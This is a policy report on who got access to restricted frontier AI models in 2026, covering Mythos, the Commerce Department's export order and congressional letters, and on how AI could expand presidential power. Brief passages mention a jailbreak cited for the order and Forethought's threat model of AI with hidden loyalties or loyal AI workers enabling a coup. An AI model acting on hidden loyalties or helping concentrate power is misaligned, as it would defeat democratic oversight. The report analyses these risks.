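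A state that relies on an AI company also depends on that company's relations with the federal government. The Washington Examiner's *Newsom bets California government on Trump-scrutinized Anthropic AI* reports that California was expanding its use of Claude while the Trump administration moved to restrict Anthropic's most advanced models and labelled the company a potential supply-chain risk. An open-weight model is safer in this respect, because nobody can remotely switch off a copy that a state runs on its own machines.

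Texas could run an existing model rather than build its own, the possibility Cowen raised. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot released in July 2026, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and the chipmaker AMD (2026) ran it on eight of its chips. Featherless, which hosts open-weight models, puts the hardware at $740,000. Renting costs less upfront. The cloud company Hyperstack ran the model on 32 Nvidia chips for $64 an hour, or about $560,000 for a year of continuous use.

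A state with thousands of officials would need more than that. According to Northflank, Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for regular service, which would cost about $1.1 million a year at Hyperstack's price per chip. All of these companies sell chips or hosting, and their figures leave out the pay of the engineers who would run the system. Still, $1.1 million a year is a small sum for Texas or New York City.

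A town or a small party could spend much less. Hyperstack had the model answering questions eleven minutes after starting it, so a party could rent the same machines only when it needed them. A ten-hour day before a budget debate would cost $640. For continuous use, Featherless charges $7,592 a month to run the smaller GLM-5.2 on dedicated chips. It says the same work would have cost about $150,000 a month with Anthropic's Opus. Someone with only a good home computer would be further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models from up to a year earlier. With D = 4, a one-year lag gives a factor of 8.

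A state might refuse to use a Chinese model for political or security reasons. The best American open-weight model in December 2026 was Amazon Ergo, and Raschka found that it matched a score closed models had reached 177 days earlier. Avoiding Chinese models would therefore put a state about three months further behind and raise the factor from about 1.7 to 2.7.

Many states may find staff and rules a bigger problem than computing costs. *State AI Rollouts Are Outrunning Their Own Governance* (Sofi, 2026) cites a survey in which employees at 82 percent of state technology offices used generative AI daily by late 2024, and another in which only 24 percent of states had rules for the data involved. Code for America still rates most states' AI readiness as "Developing." A state could run Kimi K3 on its own benefits records without sending them to an outside company, but it would need staff who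 could prepare the records and check the results.

An open-weight model would work well for a governor's questions about school funding or hospital demand, where the state has most of the relevant data. It would help less with a terrorist threat, where the important evidence may be in federal intelligence files. Access to data also matters for Cowen's question about founding a small party just to get access. When anyone can rent a strong model for $640 a day, founding a party would be worthwhile only if it gave its founders government data or a model that nobody else could use.

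## Who was given access to the most restricted models in 2026?

The first users of Claude Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model, included technology companies, some large American banks and the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects secret government networks. The civilian agency that helps defend other federal networks waited about two months for access, and the Federal Reserve still had no access after three months. Members of Congress got briefings and a demonstration. Anthropic chose the first users, but in June the Commerce Department took control of access to the newest version.

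Anthropic held Mythos back because it was so good at hacking. As far as anyone has reported, its users mostly scanned software for flaws and did not ask it how a bill would work or how a senator might vote. We can therefore learn a lot from the case about who gets a scarce model and who decides, but little about how much political power the model gives them. However, *NSA Runs Anthropic's Mythos AI Despite Pentagon's Supply-Chain Risk Label* describes Mythos as a general-purpose model, so an agency that got it for security work could have asked it about policy too.

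### April: Anthropic chooses the first users

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It gave the model to 12 launch partners in its Project Glasswing programme and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, Quartz reported. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan and Amazon's cloud business, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. The company also briefed the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

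CISA, which helps protect federal networks, banks and power plants, at first received only a briefing. Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* reported later in April that the agency did not have the model. Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* had already reported that the NSA did, although Anthropic had not named it publicly. A Commerce Department centre that tests AI models was reportedly testing Mythos. The Treasury was negotiating for access, and so was Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, on behalf of civilian agencies.

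The NSA had access even though it belongs to the Defense Department, which was trying to cut off Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of AI. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, personally approved an arrangement for Anthropic to keep supplying the agency. This was partly because intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run rival models on their classified networks, while Mythos could run on older chips. The contract then under negotiation would have barred the model from processing Americans' data.

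The NSA also reportedly got help from Anthropic's engineers, who by June were showing its officials how to use Mythos in offensive cyber operations and building custom applications for them, according to *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026). An agency with access but no such help would have found it harder to get as much from the same model.

Axios could not establish why CISA was behind. The agency had lost about a third of its staff since the beginning of 2025, so it may have been slow to ask. It was also out of favour, and a source quoted in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) said President Trump associated it with a former director's claims that the 2020 election had been secure. None of these reports says that the NSA blocked anyone, and either reason would be enough to explain the lag.

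Other civilian agencies were waiting for White House approval. The federal chief information officer, Gregory Barbaccia, told Cabinet officials in April that the president's budget office was working on safeguards before clearing a modified Mythos for wider use. Many agencies therefore needed approval from officials close to the president as well as an offer from Anthropic, which was choosing the users at this stage.

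Congress's first contact with the model was through its staff. OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to House Homeland Security Committee staff in late April, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. By then, OpenAI was releasing its own restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in tiers. OpenAI said it had also briefed other House and Senate committees and the White House.

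### May: a demonstration for Congress and a delay for British banks

In May, Anthropic executives showed members of the Homeland Security Committee how Mythos could find flaws in software and reason about them. Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* quotes a committee aide who called it one of the first live demonstrations to Congress and said it had reinforced the need for federal agencies, including civilian ones, to get the best American models. Members asked whether Anthropic's legal fight with the Pentagon was delaying access for agencies such as CISA.

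A demonstration shows legislators that a model works, but they cannot use the model afterwards to check what officials tell them. This soon mattered for a claim by General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, who had briefed Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, the two leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee. Warner then said publicly that, according to Rudd, Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours.

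The Economist's defence editor replied on X that an American official thought Warner had misunderstood. The official said the work was red-teaming, in which authorised testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports both versions. Warner is the top Democrat on the committee that oversees the NSA, but the public had only his account of a conversation and an anonymous official's correction of it.

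In May, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said British banks still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model, six weeks after it first caused concern. He said Anthropic had offered it on a trial basis, but the matter was "somewhat caught up in the process with the US administration", according to iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*. Bailey could not explain why the process differed from one company to another.

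Axios reported that the NSA's British counterparts said in April they could use Mythos through the UK AI Security Institute. British security officials therefore had the model before British banks did, whereas some American banks had it before the main US civilian cyber agency. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, had already objected to limiting such a model to a select group of large American companies. He wanted all relevant institutions to have it so that it did not distort competition, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026).

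### June: the Commerce Department takes control

Access widened in early June, when Anthropic added more than 150 organisations in 15 countries to Project Glasswing. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that CISA finally got full access to the model around 10 June, but without clear White House guidance on how to use it. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) report in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that technology chiefs at other agencies complained of the same problem.

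Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026) reported that officials had discussed having CISA centrally scan other agencies' networks with Mythos. This could have let departments benefit from the model without holding it themselves, but it would also have made them depend on CISA, which now had far fewer staff.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 was the successor to Mythos Preview, and Fable 5 was a publicly released version of Mythos 5. The department reportedly used an "is informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs an export licence. Export law normally concerns goods and technology going abroad, but this order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

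The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models worldwide. The administration cited national security without giving details, and later accounts described the problem as a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Fortune (2026) traced the decision to a warning from Amazon, one of the first Glasswing partners. An administration official said that any future model more capable than Mythos would have to go through the government before release, although the president's executive order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary review.

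Even the NSA, whose importance to national security had helped it get Mythos early, lost part of its access. Defense One reported that some of its analysts learned on a Friday in June that they could no longer use Mythos 5, the newest version, though one source said the agency might still have earlier versions under older arrangements. The official who had disputed Warner's account said the NSA's red teams had relied on Project Glasswing for their authority to use the model. CISA's new access, by contrast, was to Mythos Preview, which the Commerce order did not name.

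The Commerce Department then restored access in two stages. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a defined group of "trusted partners". On 30 June the department lifted the export controls entirely. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Anthropic had added new safeguards by then, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic's Mythos AI risks are a ‘real issue’*.

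For those four days, a cabinet member was in effect choosing who could use the model. In April, Anthropic had made the list and officials had decided only which parts of the government might join it, but now Commerce was also deciding for private companies.

In the same week, on 26 June, OpenAI restricted public access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, after discussions with the administration but apparently without any formal order. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) relays a report by The Information that officials had asked for the restriction because of national security concerns. A request is harder for a court or legislature to examine than an order, because there may be no document setting out its legal basis. A company might also hesitate to refuse a request just after a competitor lost two products overnight.

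### What Congress knew about the order

Four days after the order, several legislators responsible for cyber security had not heard the administration's reasons for it. Mike Rounds, the Republican who chairs the Senate's armed services subcommittee on cyber security, said he had not been briefed on the reasoning and would withhold judgment. Angus King, an independent who sits with the Democrats, had not seen a full justification and wondered whether hostility to Anthropic had played a part. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, complained that political appointees were deciding instead of experts. CyberScoop reported these reactions in *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order*.

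Rounds's answer is the most informative because he belonged to the president's party and chaired a relevant subcommittee. Cowen worried in Marginal Revolution that a party holding the White House and Congress might have something close to a monopoly on AI analysis. But Rounds did not know why the administration had shut down a model, let alone have special access to it.

On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They had inferred the legal form of the order from public accounts and conversations with experts, so they first asked him to confirm it. They then asked whether the department had consulted and given public notice, as the law requires before it controls an emerging technology, and if not, why it could skip those steps.

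In several of their questions, the members asked for the technical tests, the names of the people who took part in them, and the facts behind the finding that foreign military intelligence might use the models. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether Commerce had tested every developer by the same standard. If a freely downloadable model could do what Mythos 5 did, the order would have burdened Anthropic's users without keeping the capability from anyone else.

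The remaining questions were about procedure. The members asked when officials had first raised their concern with Anthropic and whether those officials had given the company a chance to fix the problem. They also asked what it would take to lift the order, who in the administration would decide, and whether other developers would get similar letters. They requested answers by 26 June and offered to meet in a classified session. Lutnick partly restored access on 26 June.

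On 3 August, five Democratic senators, including Warner, were still asking many of the same questions. Their letter (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) went to six senior officials, including Wiles, Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The senators argued that because Congress had delegated the power to control exports, the executive must keep Congress fully informed about how it used that power. They asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

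The senators' nine requests were mostly about future cases. They asked what standards and legal powers the administration would use to restrict a model, which agencies and officials would be responsible, and what criteria would govern tightening or lifting a restriction. They also asked what role outside experts could play and how a company could contest a decision. Another request was about changes that officials informally press a developer to make under threat of an export control, and how the government records them. That request would cover much of what could have passed between the administration and OpenAI over GPT-5.6. The senators also asked how the administration would avoid disrupting legitimate users and whether its actions were pushing customers towards Chinese models. They concluded that the country needed rules set by statute.

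Neither group asked for Congress to have the model. In their letters, they defended the interests of companies, customers, allies and agencies, and Congress's right to an explanation. The equivalent in the Medicare dispute of 2003 would have been to ask why the executive had restricted access to its actuary, without asking for an actuary for Congress. Legislators may have had little use for a hacking tool. They might ask for the restricted model if it were the best available at estimating the cost of a bill.

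### The Federal Reserve's wait

The Federal Reserve had helped to warn banks about Mythos. Jerome Powell, then its chair, joined Bessent in summoning the heads of large banks to the Treasury on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reported that the Fed and another regulator later paused some cyber security examinations to give the largest banks time to strengthen their systems.

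On 15 July, 99 days after the meeting, Powell's successor Kevin Warsh told the Senate Banking Committee that he was still trying to get access to Mythos. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," he said. He had been asking authorities across the government on behalf of the Fed and other institutions, and he also wanted access to other new models. CNBC reported the testimony in *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), but could not establish whether the Fed had got Mythos in the following week.

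By then JPMorgan, which the Fed supervises, had been using Mythos since April. Some of the organisations in Anthropic's programme reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws between April and July, while the Fed was waiting, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). The organisations counted these themselves, and Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many have been fixed. Still, the Fed had a lot to check, since its Fedwire system carried more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, as Mueller notes.

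Trump had chosen Warsh himself, which makes it less likely that the White House was punishing an independent central bank. CNBC described the episode as another sign of confusion over who was in charge of AI policy. The director of the Commerce Department's testing centre had just resigned after three months, and Trump's AI adviser had left his post in March. Confusion can still produce unequal access, because institutions with direct contacts at Anthropic or the White House have an advantage when there is no ordinary way to apply.

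Congress could not easily find out which institutions had Mythos either. In June, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, asked federal bank regulators which large banks could use it, or how many. The officials, including one from the Fed, declined to share details, according to Punchbowl News' *Vault*. Without that information, lawmakers cannot judge whether access is distributed fairly.

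### Access by December

Robert Wright reported in Nonzero that the Trump administration had Mythos, but in July this was true of only some agencies. The NSA had the model in April and CISA in June, while other agencies were waiting for instructions. JPMorgan got it before CISA did, so access was not limited to organizations connected with national security. These differences count against treating the executive branch as a single user that gains or loses as a whole.

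The evidence supports a narrower claim about the executive. Once the government stepped in, officials answerable to the president decided, without a vote in Congress or advance court approval, who could use the newest model. The NSA was a favoured user, but Commerce and the White House had the power to refuse access. A president could use the same methods to deny Congress a model for policy analysis, but would need a different justification if the model was poor at hacking.

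The gap in general analysis between the public and the agencies with early access closed fairly quickly. In July, FedScoop's *FBI sees Anthropic's Mythos as a law enforcement challenge* reported that Mythos 5 was still open only to a group approved by the US government, but that a model with the same underlying technology was available worldwide. That model, Fable 5, had become available again on about 1 July, twelve weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fable 5 is probably at least as good at policy questions as the older Preview. If so, the agencies led the public on such work by at most twelve weeks, which is a factor of about 1.6 in capability, given a doubling every four months.

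Congress and the courts gained an easier way to buy Anthropic's general products. An agreement announced on 27 October gives all three branches of the federal government, as well as states and cities, a 40 percent discount on Claude, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. The agreement covers sensitive but not classified work. Buyers pay by usage, whereas an earlier offer charged eligible federal agencies $1 per user. An office that asks many questions therefore now needs a budget for them.

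Mythos itself remained restricted in December. Anthropic put version 5.2 on Amazon's cloud service for American government work and opened it to public-sector cyber security teams that pass its checks and meet further conditions. The consulting firm Booz Allen, an earlier user, says that one analyst with Mythos Preview reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, which used to take a larger team several months. People who know the systems still have to confirm each flaw and approve the repair, unwire.hk notes. A short-staffed agency such as CISA may therefore get less from the model than the NSA does.

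| Institution or group | Access | Date in 2026 | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 organisations, including JPMorgan | Mythos Preview | April | Anthropic |
| NSA | Mythos Preview; parts of the agency later lost Mythos 5 | April; June | Anthropic, with reported White House approval; then Commerce |
| CISA | None at first, then full use of Mythos Preview | April; about 10 June | Not publicly known; White House officials were involved |
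| House Homeland Security Committee | Staff briefings, then a demonstration | April; May | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| British banks | None | As of May | Held up in a US administration process, according to Bailey |
| All users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Suspended worldwide | 12 June | Commerce ordered limits; Anthropic switched the models off |
| "Trusted partners" | Mythos 5 restored | 26 June | Commerce |
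| Public users of GPT-5.6 | Limited | 26 June | OpenAI, after talks with the administration |
| Public users of Fable 5 | Restored | About 1 July | Commerce lifted its controls; Anthropic reopened access |
| Federal Reserve | None | As of 15 July | "Not the deciders", said Warsh of the Fed |
| Approved public-sector cyber teams | Mythos 5.2 | December | Anthropic |

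## How could AI analysis strengthen a president or prime minister?

AI analysis would strengthen a president mainly against his own officials, because he could find out what they are doing and check what they tell him. He would gain as much power over Congress and the courts only if AI also carried out his orders, replacing people who sometimes refuse, delay or leak. American civilian agencies still seem far from using AI in that way. A prime minister with a parliamentary majority has less power to gain over the legislature than a president does, but more to gain over other ministers.

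### Rozenshtein's five mechanisms

In 1952 President Truman predicted that his successor, General Eisenhower, would sit in the Oval Office saying "Do this! Do that!" and that nothing would happen. Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, quotes this to argue that the main limit on presidents has always been practical. One person cannot supervise nearly three million employees in some 400 agencies, or even know what most of them are doing. He thinks AI could remove much of that limit, using tools that existed in 2025 or would exist soon. Of the five mechanisms he describes, four expand what a president can do, and one, in which AI stands in for the president's preferences, tightens the president's control over the officials who carry out the work.

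Emergencies already give presidents extra powers. More than 40 national emergencies were in force when Rozenshtein spoke in October 2025, and courts usually defer to a president who invokes one. He fears that AI-assisted attacks on power grids or banks would make the threat permanent, and that surveillance begun in a two-day crisis would continue afterwards. The president's AI might also determine what counts as a threat. A court that defers to officials about an emergency would probably defer to a classified forecast too, so analysis alone could add to the president's power.

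Agencies cannot pursue every breach of the law, so they pursue the cases they think matter most. Rozenshtein argues that Congress set harsh penalties expecting officials to ignore most minor breaches. A president whose AI found every visa overstay or tax error could punish far more people than Congress intended. He could also claim that the Constitution required this, because it makes him responsible for seeing that the laws are faithfully executed.

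Enforcement also requires someone to decide which suspected breaches to investigate. According to FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026), the agency that runs Medicare uses about 250 models a day to screen four to five million claims, and has roughly 500 fraud investigators. If the investigators follow the models' ranking of cases, whoever sets the ranking decides which cases they take, and a president could influence that person more easily than 500 investigators.

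Rozenshtein also imagines a White House that responds to a scandal with millions of personalised messages. One voter would read that an investigation threatened police funding, while her neighbour would read that it was a partisan witch hunt. The First Amendment limits the government's control over other people's speech, but he finds nothing in it that limits how much the government itself may say. AI changed opinions in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but their participants had agreed to a conversation. Unsolicited messages may have much less effect.

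In national security, secrecy would hide the AI's work from Congress, and even the officials in charge might be unable to explain its decisions. The law professor Ashley Deeks calls this combination the double black box.

An AI trained on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts could also strengthen the president. Rozenshtein estimates that even the most diligent president has time for only 20 or 30 major issues and delegates the rest. The AI would predict the president's views on the delegated issues, and officials would check their work against those predictions.

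An AI that only advised could support part of each mechanism, but the more extreme versions need automation:

| Mechanism | What analysis could do | What needs automation |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers | Give a president grounds for declaring an emergency | Monitor networks and payments continuously |
| Full enforcement | Find likely offenders | Start cases against all of them |
| Information dominance | Choose messages and audiences | Write and send millions of personal messages |
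| Secrecy in national security | Give secret advice that outsiders cannot check | Launch an attack before anyone can object |
| Stand-in for the president's preferences | Tell officials what he would probably want | Block their decisions or make new ones |

### One decision under two designs

DiNapoli's single model for the president, which he expects to matter more, would handle a decision very differently from Rozenshtein's design. The difference would show in a rule on wetlands permits, one of Rozenshtein's examples, if the president had never mentioned wetlands.

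Under Rozenshtein's design, an official at the Environmental Protection Agency drafts the rule and submits it to the AI. The AI finds nothing about wetlands in the president's statements but a lot about energy, and predicts that he would want faster permits for pipelines. The official rewrites the draft, and the agency issues the rule. The president hears about the rule only if his staff include it in the sample of decisions they show him to check that the AI still predicts his views correctly.

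Under DiNapoli's design, the agency's draft and data go to the president's model. One AI agent summarises what the rule would do to wetlands, another estimates its effect on energy projects, a third checks the law and a fourth looks for weaknesses in the proposal. A central interface presents the results to the president, who asks questions and might learn that the agency has dropped an option he would have liked. He then decides and gives an order, which officials still have to carry out.

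Rozenshtein's design extends the president's influence to thousands of decisions he never sees, though the staff who choose the AI's training data would have some of that influence. DiNapoli's design makes the president less dependent on his agency heads, but only for decisions he has time to consider. DiNapoli is probably right about wars and crises, where presidents make the decisions themselves. Rozenshtein's design would matter more for routine work, such as benefit claims and immigration cases.

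An AI might not predict a president's wishes very well. The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith, in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, cited an American attack on a boat near Venezuela in September 2025. The commander ordered a second strike, and President Trump later said he would not have wanted it. Goldsmith doubted that an AI trained on Trump's preferences would have predicted this. Rozenshtein conceded that those preferences are "unstable" and that AI would help least with such prominent decisions. He expects AI to do better in distant parts of the bureaucracy, where nobody now spends much time working out what the president wants.

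Goldsmith also pointed out that officials from different agencies learn from their discussions and sometimes bring up facts the president did not know. An AI that only predicted the president's preferences would leave those facts out. DiNapoli's design avoids this problem if the facts are in the data. DiNapoli imagines President Kennedy consulting such a model during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The CIA had vastly underestimated the number of Soviet troops in Cuba and did not know that the Soviet Union had already moved nuclear-armed missiles there. DiNapoli thinks AI would have improved the intelligence, but a model that relied on the same reports might have repeated the mistakes.

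### What the law would limit

A president could use such a model with few legal restrictions. DiNapoli notes that most rules on federal AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which the president does not have to follow. He finds some limits in privacy law, records law and the president's duty to make certain decisions personally.

The Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, would apply to a president who used an AI model to monitor Americans. It may also limit the personal data that the government could use to train a model. Companies have gathered such data with little restriction, so the government might avoid that limit by using a company's finished model, as the NSA did with Mythos.

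In January 2026, DiNapoli thought the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which makes presidents' official records public property, might cover a president's questions to an AI model and the model's answers. But on 1 April the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the act unconstitutional and said the president need not comply with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping*. By custom, the executive branch treats that office's opinions as binding.

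Historians and watchdog groups sued, as *A New Low?* (Shaub, 2026) describes. On 20 May Judge John Bates found the Presidential Records Act likely constitutional and ordered most staff in the Executive Office of the President to comply, according to The Standing's *DOJ opinion declares Presidential Records Act unconstitutional* (2026). Because that order was only preliminary, Congress or a later investigator may never be able to read what a president asked his AI. Even if his staff kept the exchange, he might claim executive privilege, a president's right to keep some advice confidential.

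The Supreme Court has recognised that a president must perform some acts personally, so deferring to the model might break the Constitution. DiNapoli asks whether replacing members of the cabinet with AI agents would also break it. A breach would be hard to prove, because a signature looks the same whether or not the president thought about the document, and the records that might show whether the president did are themselves in dispute.

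The president's legal control over officials has grown. On 29 June 2026, in Trump v. Slaughter, the Supreme Court struck down the law that stopped presidents from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause (Mayer Brown, 2026). In *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, the Congressional Research Service expects the decision to apply to similar commissions that exercise executive power. With fewer legal limits, practical difficulties make up more of what still restricts a president's control, and AI could reduce those difficulties.

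### Officials who refuse, delay and leak

The officials who receive a president's order may have reasons not to carry it out. O'Keefe and colleagues note that the law protects officials who refuse to break it, that a later administration might prosecute those who obeyed, and that some officials find an order wrong. Rozenshtein adds that career civil servants can delay an order or interpret it in a way the president did not intend. AI agents would have none of these motives unless somebody built them in.

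Congress often learns of abuses only because someone inside the government speaks up. O'Keefe and colleagues give the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib as examples. They also worry that AI agents could finish an unlawful action before a judge could stop it. The people harmed would have to seek a remedy afterwards, which is harder to obtain, especially from the federal government.

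These losses come mostly from replacing officials, but AI analysis could cause some of them too. A president who asks an AI whether a plan is legal no longer has to ask a lawyer, who might object or talk to a journalist. If an AI had estimated the cost of the Medicare bill in 2003, Richard Foster might not have been able to testify about the estimate.

AI could also help a president find officials who are obstructing him. Rozenshtein said in his lecture that DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used Meta's Llama 2 model to classify federal employees' replies to a mass email in 2025. He said the same technology could assess loyalty or dissent. He was less certain when he spoke to Goldsmith, and said he did not know how far the team had got.

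O'Keefe and colleagues think AI favours institutions that can act as one, which the executive can do and Congress usually cannot. A government can centralise control of data centres and models more easily than control of human skills, which are spread across millions of people. The executive also has more tasks for AI to do than Congress does.

This argument is persuasive about automation but less so about analysis, because a member of Congress can ask an AI a question without anyone else's agreement. The executive was not very united in 2026 either, as its agencies' uneven access to Mythos showed.

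The most extreme version of the argument is that AI could make a coup possible, even in an established democracy. Forethought argues that a very small group could seize power if AI could replace the soldiers and civil servants whose cooperation it would otherwise need. Forethought describes three dangers: AI workers loyal to one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to systems that surpass human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design. All three require much more capable AI than existed when Forethought wrote in April 2025, and the first two also require institutions such as the armed forces to depend on AI. AI has improved a lot since then, but governments have not handed over their armies or ministries to it. The argument is therefore a better reason for caution about replacing officials with AI than about giving a president an AI adviser.

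### How much AI the government uses

Goldsmith was very sceptical that the US government could build anything like Rozenshtein's system within three to five years. The government's inventory of AI uses partly supports his view. Reported uses rose from 710 in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), but nearly 60 percent of the projects with a stated stage were pilots or not yet in use. Eleven small agencies reported only 60 uses between them.

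The growth in real use is hard to measure. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put the increase since 2024 at 105 percent, while Brookings put it at 69 percent because it started from a higher 2024 total. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425 mainly because it began including research projects, its spokeswoman said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. A count also doesn't measure how much each use matters. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, has a chatbot with more than 95,000 users, FedTech reports.

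The inventory leaves out the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community, where Rozenshtein's concerns about secrecy are strongest. It also goes out of date quickly. The FBI listed 50 uses in January 2026, but its chief AI officer later said the bureau had approved 139, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026).

A lack of staff has slowed adoption. Brookings found that between the start of 2025 and its report in April 2026, the government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. FedTech reports that staff cuts at the tax service included 63 employees who had been working on AI. Brookings also describes a risk-averse culture in which technologists often need a superior's explicit support before they will experiment.

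The administration is pushing agencies to use AI more widely. In August 2026 a senior official at the federal personnel office complained that agencies had been "overly cautious" about AI in hiring, according to Federal News Network's *OPM calls for wider AI adoption in federal hiring process* (2026). The strictest safeguards apply only when AI is the "principal basis" for a decision. An official who nearly always accepts an AI's recommendation could still count as the decision-maker, so agencies might hand much of their judgment to AI without triggering those safeguards.

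Slow adoption is a bigger obstacle to Rozenshtein's design than to DiNapoli's. Dozens of agencies would have to install and follow Rozenshtein's AI, which guides officials across the government, while only one office would have to use DiNapoli's model for the president, though it would still depend on data from the agencies. Rozenshtein accepts that his full system may take a long time. But he says the government could already build a model to score every asylum application, and an administration could set it to refuse or accept nearly everyone. He also thinks making the president even 10 percent more powerful would be a very big change.

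### Ignored advice, audit logs and elections

Better advice doesn't help a president who ignores it. Kennedy rejected his military chiefs' advice to bomb Cuba during the missile crisis, and a president could reject an AI's advice even more easily because an AI cannot resign in protest. A president might also choose an AI that flatters him, which DiNapoli warns could create a dangerous echo chamber at the highest level of government. Such a president would gain little from DiNapoli's design, but Rozenshtein's would still work for him because it spreads his preferences regardless of how he formed them.

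AI could make officials easier to check, because a computer can store every question and answer, while a conversation in a corridor leaves no record. DiNapoli suggests that dividing the president's model into separate agents would help show which agent did what. But agencies have so far kept poor records of how they manage AI. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information on risk management.

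An inspector general examined five AI systems that help the IRS select its enforcement work, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). Two of the systems had no documented impact assessment, and four had no record of data quality tests. In August 2026, the National Archives exempted AI used for "personal convenience" from record-keeping rules, according to Will's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (2026).

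Even complete logs would not help Congress supervise the president if only the White House could read them, though they would still help him supervise his officials.

Goldsmith also asked Rozenshtein why greater presidential control would be bad. Voters elect the president but not civil servants, so an official who quietly obstructs a lawful policy is obstructing the voters' choice. The Supreme Court used a similar argument in Slaughter. According to Mayer Brown, it reasoned that the power to dismiss officials keeps them accountable to the president, "and the President to the people." Rozenshtein replied that a balance between the president, Congress and the bureaucracy may reflect what people want better than the president alone does. He also asked people to imagine the other party having the same power.

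Much of this disagreement depends on whether the AI would obey unlawful orders. Many of the objections would not apply to an AI that promptly carried out every lawful policy and refused every unlawful one, but Rozenshtein says it is far from obvious how to build one. Elections also restrain a president only if voters find out what he has done, and they have often found out from the kind of officials AI would replace.

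### How a prime minister differs

A prime minister with a majority already has control over the legislature, and better analysis would add little to it beyond warning of a rebellion. But a prime minister may have less control within the government than a president does. In Britain, Acts of Parliament usually give powers to the minister in charge of a department. A prime minister who dislikes that minister's decision has to persuade the minister to change it or appoint someone else.

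DiNapoli's design could therefore change relations within a cabinet considerably. A prime minister's office is small and gets most of its facts from departments. With a model that could read the departments' data, a prime minister could check the health minister's account of hospital waiting lists without asking the health minister's officials. Ministers would have good reason to withhold their data, especially in a coalition, where some belong to a rival party.

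The law would restrain a British prime minister less than an American president. A government with a majority can usually change the rules on records and privacy, and British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. Some other parliamentary countries, such as Germany, have constitutional courts that can overturn such laws.

A prime minister, however, is easier to remove. An American president normally serves a full four-year term, but a prime minister's own party can force a resignation at almost any time. Its members could use a public forecasting model to judge whether keeping their leader would soon lose them their seats. Failed automation can also threaten the whole government. Brookings notes that a highly publicised failure in the Netherlands contributed to the government's collapse.

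## Can legislatures get analysis good enough to check the executive?

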